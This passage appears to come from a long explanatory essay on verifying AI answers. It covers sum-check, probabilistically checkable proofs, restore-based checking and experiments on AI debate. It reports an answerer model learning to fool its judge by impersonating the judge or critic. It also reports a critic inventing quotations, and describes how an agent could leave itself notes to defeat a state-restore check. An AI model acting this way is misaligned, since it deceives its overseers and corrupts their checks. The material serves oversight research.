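| y | 100 (60) | 43y + 59 | 83y + 59 | 7 | 34 (57) |
| z | 34 (57) | 35z + 11 | 12z + 11 | 90 | 81 (30) |

The checker evaluates the original formula at x = 40, y = 7 and z = 90 and gets 30. The answerer's last claim was 81, so the answerer loses.

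The answerer had to lie in every round. The true formula for x adds up to 24, so a formula that adds up to 25 must be different. Both are straight lines, and two different straight lines agree at no more than one of the 101 numbers. Here they agree at 0. If the checker had drawn 0, the next claim would have been 5, which is true, and the answerer could have sent honest formulas from then on and passed. With any other number, the next claim is also false, so the answerer has to send a false formula for y too.

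The answerer therefore has three chances to escape detection, each with probability at most 1/101, so its total chance is at most 3/101, or about 3%. In general, Katz's limit is the sum of the variables' degrees (the highest power of each variable in the formula) divided by the number of values the checker can draw.

In an ordinary tree, a wrong answer forces at least one wrong sub-answer, and the checker has to guess which one. In sum-check, a wrong claim forces the answerer to give a formula that is wrong at almost every number, so nearly any random draw leads to another wrong claim. The path also leaves the tree, because x = 40 is not one of the original cases. With 20 variables, a random branch finds a lone wrong leaf about once in a million draws. If the checker runs sum-check with a prime just above a billion instead of 101, a false total goes undetected at most once in 50 million runs.

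The method also works for questions with yes-or-no answers. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Shamir's proof that a judge who sends only random messages can settle every problem in PSPACE uses this translation.

### Making one error show up everywhere

The same algebra lets a checker test a written proof by reading a few random places in it. Suppose the answerer writes a table of the formula's values at every combination of x, y and z from 0 to 100, instead of only at the eight leaves. The table has 101³ = 1,030,301 entries.

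Now suppose the answerer changes the value at the leaf (1, 1, 1) from 10 to 11 and fills in the rest of the table to match. This adds xyz to the formula, and xyz is zero only where x, y or z is zero, so exactly 1,000,000 entries change. Checking a single random entry therefore reveals the error 97% of the time. The same number of entries change whichever leaf the answerer alters.

A dishonest answerer might instead alter only one entry, or fill in a table that follows no formula. The checker guards against this by reading a few entries along random lines through the table, where the values should form a straight line. If only a small share of the table is wrong, the checker can work out the right value for any entry from others on the same line.

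Complexity theorists call a proof in this form a probabilistically checkable proof. They showed in the 1990s that an ordinary proof can be rewritten this way for any problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The new proof is only polynomially longer, and the checker reads a fixed number of its bits, regardless of its length. Drucker's redundant debate transcripts apply the same idea to a debate. The answerer has to commit to the whole table before it learns which entries the checker will read. Otherwise, it could make up each entry to fit its earlier ones.

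### Leaves without a formula

At the end of sum-check, the checker evaluated the formula at (40, 7, 90). If the eight leaves were instead traffic tables, and a person judged whether each one showed steady traffic, the person could judge the table numbered (1, 0, 1), but there would be no table (40, 7, 90) to judge.

If the checker constructed a formula that agrees with the eight verdicts and evaluated it at (40, 7, 90), the person would have to judge every table, which is the work the method was supposed to save. The formula's value at that point is a weighted sum of all eight verdicts, and none of the weights is zero modulo 101. For example, the verdict on the first table has weight 81 and the verdict on the last has weight 51.

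A trained model that predicts human verdicts has a formula, because it is a program that multiplies and adds numbers. The answerer could therefore use algebra to prove what the model would output. This would show that the answer follows from the model's predictions, but the overseer would still need people to check whether those predictions are right.

Complexity theorists call this obstacle a failure to relativise. A result relativises if it still holds when everyone involved can query the same black box, whatever the box contains. Shamir's theorem doesn't relativise, because its proof needs the box to answer questions like the one about table (40, 7, 90). The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE does relativise, because a debate always ends at a real leaf. Chen and colleagues cite the view of the UK government's AI Security Institute that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise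 to be relevant to AI safety. That is a reasonable rule of thumb when the judge is a person, but not when a program can settle the leaves.

### Why some computations need every judgment

Chen and colleagues looked for a single-answerer proof that relativises, but Barbara and colleagues showed in a 2025 paper that no such proof can cover every computation.

Imagine 1,000 sealed envelopes, each containing a random 0 or 1. The answerer has opened them all and claims that the number of ones is even. The checker can question the answerer for as long as it likes but wants to open few envelopes itself.

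Suppose the number of ones is actually odd. The answerer picks one envelope at random and acts as an honest answerer would if that envelope contained the other digit. That change would make the number of ones even, so the answerer can follow the honest strategy to the end. The checker notices nothing unless it opens that envelope. If it opens 50 envelopes, it has a 5% chance of opening that one, so it accepts the false claim almost as often as a true one.

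Barbara and colleagues allow the checker to reject a true claim a third of the time and accept a false one just as often. Even then, it must open at least a third of the envelopes. Cryptography can't help, because cheating takes no more work than answering honestly, so an answerer with limited computing power can cheat in the same way.

Barbara and colleagues prove a similar limit on the length of the answerer's message. Suppose the answerer claims that a solution of t bits exists, and the checker can test a proposed solution only by consulting the black box. Then the answerer can't convince the checker with a message much shorter than t bits, even if the checker consults the box far more than t times. There are relatively few possible short messages, and even across all of them, the checker would look at too few places in the box to learn whether a solution exists.

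Some black boxes do allow short proofs. Barbara and colleagues mention, for example, a box that signs its answers, so that the answerer can show them to others but can't forge them. An overseer could ask people to sign their verdicts, but someone would still have to give every verdict, so signing would save the judges no work.

### Filling in the judgments and sampling them

The envelope claim is as fragile as a claim can be, since changing any single digit reverses it. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases. Their most economical protocol covers computations whose result survives errors in up to a share ε of the judgments, and it works as follows:

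1. The answerer carries out the whole computation and lists every question it would put to the judge, with the answer it expects. It sends the checker a short fingerprint of the list. Nobody can feasibly find a second list with the same fingerprint, so the answerer can no longer change its entries.
2. The answerer proves that the computation, with the listed answers filled in, gives the claimed result. With the answers filled in there is no black box left, so the algebraic methods work.
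3. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random, the answerer reveals them, and the judge settles each one. A single wrong entry means rejection.

If the claimed result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the entries must be false, because otherwise the computation would still have produced the right result. The chance that the sample misses all of them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is never more than about 13.5%. For a computation that tolerates errors in 1% of its judgments, the sample is 200 judgments, whether the computation contains ten thousand or ten million.

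Here the checker goes straight to random leaves instead of following a branch. The proof in step 2 covers all the combining steps above those leaves.

This takes more work than the protocol of Li and colleagues, which relies on an opponent. In the earlier tree of 970,299 leaves, where every conclusion rests on 66 of 99 sub-answers, a false root may have only about 1 false leaf in 197. Sampling all the leaves uniformly takes 591 judgments for a 95% chance of finding a false one, compared with 191 for the opponent's weighted draws. The answerer also has to fill in every leaf instead of a few hundred sub-answers per run.

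The check is harder when questions depend on earlier verdicts. In the bus report, the judge's view of which towns are similar determines which traffic tables matter, so an answerer that lies about the first verdict also changes which questions it should ask later. The fingerprint solves this because the proof in step 2 covers the questions as well as the answers.

Chen and colleagues also give a version without fingerprints, which is sound against an answerer with unlimited computing power. The answerer first sends a short checksum for each level of questions that depend on one another, then proves each level separately. The number of judgments grows with the number of levels, and the checker's own program does more work as the computation gets larger.

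Fragile computations can still be checked if the black box follows a formula. The answerer commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The checker picks a random number, asks for the value of each polynomial there, sends the first value to the box, and compares the box's reply with the second. If even one recorded answer is false, the second polynomial is wrong almost everywhere, so this one question to the box will very probably reveal the error.

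Chen and colleagues suggest using this for databases, including the web, since any database can be extended into a formula of this kind. But the value at a random point depends on the entire database, just as the value at (40, 7, 90) depended on all eight verdicts, so someone would have to either read the whole database to compute it or prepare the extended version in advance. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards handling boxes that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which might one day include some human judgments.

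### Restoring the model before each question

The fingerprints rely on the answerer being unable to solve certain mathematical problems. Guan and colleagues doubt that it is wise to assume this of very capable AI. They point to recent AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard some logic problems are. They also point to a much faster attack on the problem behind elliptic-curve encryption, which relies on those results being correct.

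Their own protocol needs no such assumption, because the overseer controls the machine that the answerer runs on. The answerer computes its list of judgments and a redundant encoding of the whole computation, but doesn't send them. The checker then saves the answerer's state. To read one symbol of the encoding, it restores the saved state and asks for that symbol alone. Cross-examination in debate uses saved copies similarly, but in debate an opponent has to know what to ask.

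Suppose a false claim requires at least 11 of 100 recorded judgments to be false. An answerer that could see which entries the checker was reading could tell the truth about those and lie elsewhere. After a restore, it sees only one question and knows nothing about the others, so its replies to all the possible questions form one fixed list, as if it had written them down beforehand. It could answer every question truthfully, but those answers would lead to the correct result instead of the claimed one, and the checker would notice this when it tested the rest of the encoding.

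A wrong answer can pass one run of the check in three ways. The checker may accept an invalid encoding, or the answerer may misreport some of the sampled entries without the checker noticing. Guan and colleagues keep the chance of each of these at or below 1/12. The sample may also contain no false judgment, and they keep this chance at or below 1/6 by sampling about 1.8/ε judgments, which is 180 per run at ε = 1%. A wrong answer therefore passes a run with probability at most 1/3.

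The overseer could instead run two copies of the answerer that can't communicate. One would answer every question, the other would answer one of those questions chosen at random, and the checker would compare their replies to that question. But this can easily miss an inconsistent reply to another question. If the checker reads 100 symbols, the guaranteed chance of exposing a wrong answer drops from 2/3 to 1/150. Restoring the state avoids this loss.

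In the handwritten-digit experiment of Guan and colleagues, the program that stood in for the judge saw only six non-black pixels at a time. Each computation ran this program on many random sets of six pixels from one image and output whether more than half of its guesses matched a given digit. The table gives median results for up to 50 images, with times as multiples of the time the computation takes when run directly.

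| Judge calls in the computation | Judge calls by the checker | Checker's time | Answerer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 0.39 times | 59 times |
| 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The number of judge calls hardly changes because it depends only on how robust the computation is. A typical image tolerated wrong guesses on about 31% of the pixel sets. Guan and colleagues wanted a wrong answer to pass a single run less than once in a trillion times, and at 31% about 77 samples are enough.

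The check becomes faster than recomputing only at about seven million judge calls. The comparison puts the check at a disadvantage because Guan and colleagues had computed the program's guesses in advance, so looking one up took almost no time. If a person needed a minute for each judgment, recomputing even the smallest case would take more than four hours, and the check would take about an hour and a quarter.

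The experiment gives little evidence about whether the protocol is useful. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that, for a simple majority, the checker could have ignored the answerer and polled about as many random pixel sets itself. The protocol is needed when a computation processes the verdicts further or uses them to choose later questions, and these computations did neither. Guan and colleagues also picked images whose smallest computation was fairly robust, and the runs they report used honest answerers.

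In a second test, without a judge, they compared their method with one of the fastest existing proof systems, which uses fingerprints. Their answerer needed roughly half as much time because it had no fingerprints to compute and could use a less demanding encoding. The encoding could be less demanding because a dishonest answerer gets only one attempt per run, in front of the checker, while someone attacking an ordinary fingerprint system can try many versions in private until one happens to pass.

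The guarantee fails if the model has any memory that the restore doesn't reset. An agent that can write to a file, send a message to another agent or post on a website could leave itself a note about each question and adjust its later replies to match. The overseer must close all such channels before the questioning begins. Notes the model made earlier do no harm, because they are the same after every restore. The saved state must also include the source of any randomness the model uses.

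These conditions are realistic for a developer checking its own model, but not for a customer who reaches the model over the internet. Guan and colleagues also don't count the work of saving and restoring, although for a large model every restore means copying a lot of data.

All these protocols require the checker to have an exact description of the computation, including when to ask a person and what to do with the reply. Such a description exists for a majority vote, but nobody has written one for deciding whether a research report is sound. The open problems Chen and colleagues list include how to check tasks that people don't know how to carry out.

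### A person questioning one model

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the theory to a more familiar situation, in which a person questions a chatbot about its answer and decides whether to believe it. Chen and colleagues treat human verdicts as the definition of what is correct. In the version of Zhang and colleagues, the truth is independent of the person, who can make mistakes while checking. They prove that the person can rely on the outcome under these conditions:

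- The claim is definitely true or false, and it stays the same throughout the conversation.
- Each check that counts as evidence has a known limit on how often a false claim can pass it, whatever the model says and however the conversation has gone so far.
- There is also a known limit on how often the person carries out a check incorrectly.
- The person decides beforehand how much evidence is enough and how many rounds to allow. One failed check means rejection, and so does running out of rounds.

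The running score described earlier then limits the chance of ever accepting a false claim. A true claim is accepted with probability at least the product of its chances of passing each round, which depend on both the model replying adequately and the person checking correctly. Because these chances multiply, a few strong checks are much better than many weak ones.

Strong checks exist for some mathematical claims. If a model has multiplied two 10-by-10 tables of numbers, redoing the work takes 1,000 multiplications. Freivalds' test, one of the examples Zhang and colleagues use, multiplies both the original tables and the claimed result by the same random column of zeros and ones and compares the two outcomes. This takes about 100 multiplications and some additions, and a wrong result passes at most half the time. Requiring five passes, each with a new random column, reduces the chance of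 accepting a wrong result to at most 1 in 32.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such tests can meet both error targets even when a person couldn't do the full multiplication reliably with the same total effort. The calculation depends on assumed figures for how tiring each task is. Splitting a check into parts helps only if each part is easy enough to make up for the extra chances of a mistake.

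The hardest condition to meet outside mathematics is having a known limit on how often a false claim can pass. The conference organiser has such a limit because the list of possible conflicts is complete, but a reader of the 200-page bus report cannot establish one, however many sensible questions they ask.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on two sets of difficult exam questions, with a second language model in place of the person. The answers that this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The second model rejected most of the wrong answers that the first had been told to defend. The guarantee would apply only if the second model's chance of passing a false claim had a limit that held against any answerer. Language models acting as judges are known to favour longer answers and their own writing, and an answerer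 could exploit both preferences.

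## What experiments show about finding the faulty branch

The theorems assume either an opponent that recognises the false sub-answer at each split, or an answerer that learns to be honest because someone might check any of its sub-answers. Only experiments can show whether real models behave this way. The most direct experiment would compare checking a random branch, a branch chosen by an opponent, and the full tree on the same set of trees, but no published study has done this.

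The closest experiment to such a comparison is still OpenAI's 2018 toy experiment with handwritten digits, where a classifier did far better with six pixels chosen by two debaters than with six random ones. But pixels don't form a tree, and the honest debater could see the whole image. Later experiments with language models had modest results. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, debate did not significantly beat asking a weak judge directly when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. Training the debaters against each other raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

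### Training models to pick the branch

Guan and Hou ran the only training experiment in which the protocol picks a branch. They used prover-estimator debate, where the answerer makes that choice. The questions were multiple-choice, about passages several thousand words long, and the root claim was that a particular option is correct. Both players started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the leaves by majority vote over several checks.

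Neither player learned much. The opponent's accuracy stayed around 0.6, even though it trained directly on the stronger models' verdicts. The answerer's average reward was mostly below zero. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In the debate that Guan and Hou print, the sub-claims drift away from the claim they should support, and the opponent assigns probabilities near one half even though it has the passage.

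Guan and Hou's abstract describes players that settle into degenerate strategies and exploit the opponent's weaknesses. The training curves suggest a simpler explanation, because the answerer's behaviour hardly changed from that of the untrained model. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. But they list small models, shallow trees and unsupervised splits among their limitations, and they did not test arguments with hidden flaws. If a model can't split a question sensibly, its failure is weak evidence about the protocol.

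They also planned a baseline in which an opponent picks the sub-claim to attack, under the same depth and width limits. This would have provided part of the missing comparison, but they report no results for it.

### Training against a critic of the whole answer

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a far more capable model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model's verdicts supply the reward. The experiment tested debate in general, without splitting the problem or choosing a branch. The model solved a competition mathematics problem and, in a second role, wrote a short critique. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then decided whether the final answer was right. The answerer's reward was the share of eight such verdicts in its favour, and the critic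 received the rest.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the known answer | 77.3% |

Critique closed about 45% of the gap to training on known answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the answerer was learning to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two points, because an overseer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

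In some runs, Kenton and colleagues also told the answerer to give wrong answers. Training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak, with or without a critic, so this was a mild test of whether rewards produce honesty.

The critic behaved less well. It often pointed out steps that the solution had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. In preliminary runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words or fewer. When the judge could not reason at length, the critic invented quotations from the solution. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, because developers keep only the answerer's first response and the critic's role is to put that response under pressure. They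 worry that the length limit also stops the critic from explaining subtle errors.

In another run, Kenton and colleagues separated finding an error from getting the judge to accept it. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. This may be less of a problem in a decomposition tree, where the opponent needs the judge to see one false leaf. In the experiment, the judge had to rule on the final answer. Even after seeing a flawed step, it might have had to work out the right answer itself, since a bad argument can end in a correct number.

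### Whether the opponent needs training

A 2026 study by Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by selecting among sampled outputs, which is cheaper than actual training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 per question. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the results. Picking the best of ten solutions stood in for training the answerer, and picking the most damaging of ten critiques stood in for training the critic. The branches of the resulting large tree are alternative things the debaters could have written, not parts of one argument.

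The study covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proof. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised that score but made the solutions worse. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming questions and the puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs. Arcadia Alignment concludes that deeper debates make the judge harder to exploit, though "deeper" here means one more reply. It leaves protocols that split a problem into sub-claims to later work.

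Selecting the critic's best attempts made no significant difference, so an ordinary prompted critic did about as well as an optimised one. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, critics that did not learn alongside the answerer did no better than no critic. Both findings may hold, because an answerer may need thousands of attempts to find a fixed critic's weak points, and best-of-ten selection stops long before that. Arcadia Alignment also says its sample is too small to detect a modest benefit.

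### When the critic knows more than the judge

*When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model explains its own answer to the judge. The tasks were programming, mathematics and logic puzzles, and the models received no training. Debate improved the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) in five of eight combinations of models and subjects. The gain was 13 points on logic puzzles with Claude Opus 4.6 debating and Opus 4.5 judging, but there was no measurable gain with Qwen3.5-35B debating and the much smaller Qwen3-4B judging.

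Elasky and colleagues found a benefit only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge was capable enough to check the critic's reasoning instead of summarising it. Rebuttals gave no further benefit. Even capable judges relied heavily on the critic. For one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall, the share of cases it recognises correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop may come from harder questions, but they suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's verdict without checking it.

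The critic in this study was free to agree with the answerer. Julian Michael, who has worked on earlier debate experiments, objected in a comment that this was a grader with extra scaffolding, not an adversarial debate. The study also had no branches, and the critic gave its opinion of the complete solution.

Debate can also help people judge more accurately, but the best evidence shows they are still far less reliable than the judge the theorems assume. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology topic, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides in at most 600 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A single adviser arguing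 for one side left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Groups of judges reached 65.3% by weighted vote.

A single judge was still wrong more than four times in ten, when a coin toss would be right half the time. The judges read the whole debate, and the debaters never narrowed the dispute to a point that a layperson could look up. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

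### How often models find the first error

An opponent that chooses a branch has to find where an answer goes wrong, not just recognise that it is bad. Researchers measure a similar skill by giving a model a finished argument in numbered steps and asking for the first wrong step, if there is one.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 350 olympiad-style proofs by the older GPT-4o, which experts also labelled.

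| Proofs | Model that checks them | Says correctly whether there is an error | Names the first wrong step, or says correctly that there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | GPT-5 | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 71.7% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 71.1% | 48.0% |

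The figures from Pandit and colleagues are balanced accuracies, so a model can't score well by marking every step correct. Many weaker models marked nearly every step correct.

The gap between the last two columns shows a mild, natural form of the problem that stopped the human debates in 2020. For 56 of the 350 proofs, GPT-5.4 recognised that the proof was flawed but pointed to the wrong step. An opponent in that position would know that it should win but would still lead the judge down the wrong branch.

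The gap also appears outside mathematics. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 records of AI agents searching the web, running commands or dealing with customers. The best of 20 models labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly but identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in only 65.8% of the records. Two trained annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps, so human labelling is not perfect either.

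### From a list of steps to a tree

Solutions in Pandit and colleagues' set have about nine steps. Suppose an opponent faces nine sub-answers at each split and names the false one 70% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it finds a single wrong leaf 34% of the time in a tree of depth 3 and 12% of the time at depth 6. Picking a leaf at random finds it once in 729 attempts at depth 3 and once in about 531,000 at depth 6. Even a fallible opponent therefore does far better than chance, and models newer than those in the table probably do better than 70%.

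This calculation is only a rough guide. A step in a finished proof comes with its reasons, while a sub-answer in a tree may be a claim that the answerer hasn't yet supported. The errors in both sets of proofs are also the writers' own mistakes, and an answerer rewarded for surviving checks would have reason to hide its errors better.

Finding the faulty step is harder in longer arguments, partly because an early mistake spreads. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, using sums over a triangle of numbers and the older Llama 3.3 70B. A checker that went through the steps in order scored 99.4% on the smallest problems and 46.6% on the largest. It often accepted the faulty step because it looked reasonable, then stopped at a later step where the error became apparent. Their method, which also compares each step with what follows from it,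 scored 56.5% on the largest problems.

An opponent in a decomposition tree may have less trouble with this. As long as the answerer's splits are valid, the opponent would lose only by picking a true claim. If it picks a late claim that is false only because an earlier one was, it is still on a path of wrong answers.

Wang, Wu and colleagues come closest to testing how to choose where to check in a tree. Their system splits a proof into small transitions, arranges them as a tree and has a model rate how suspicious each one looks. It then translates the earliest suspicious transition and a few before it into Lean for a program to check. With GPT-5.4, this raised the share of exact verdicts from 72.3% to 81.4%. Without the fine splitting, the share fell to 60.9%, lower than when the model read the proof directly.

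This supports decomposition but tests a different arrangement. The model looks at every transition before choosing, so the system saves work for the Lean checker but not for the searcher. The setup also has no dishonest answerer, and the main experiments do not replace the suspicion ratings with a random draw.

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) examined eight flawed proofs by a language model and found that in all of them the model had introduced a premise without justification. Random draws would probably do badly on such proofs, because the errors are in a few claims that the whole argument depends on. Such an argument has high sensitivity, so the protocol of Li and colleagues would reject it or need many runs to expose the fault. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments on debate, but none of them tests the protocol's random choice of sub-question.

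Some errors are easy to find. In a small test in *MathCoPilot* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both rejected two deliberately flawed proofs about differential equations. In one proof, both models pointed to the same illegal step, which applied a rule to a function outside the class the rule covers. Two proofs are too few to estimate how often the models catch such errors.

Finding other errors requires knowledge that the checking model lacks. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes flawed proofs that present unfamiliar false mathematics in a rigorous form. A step-by-step checker still accepted them because its model did not know the conventions of the field. Splitting the proofs more finely would not have helped, since the model could not recognize the false step even in isolation.
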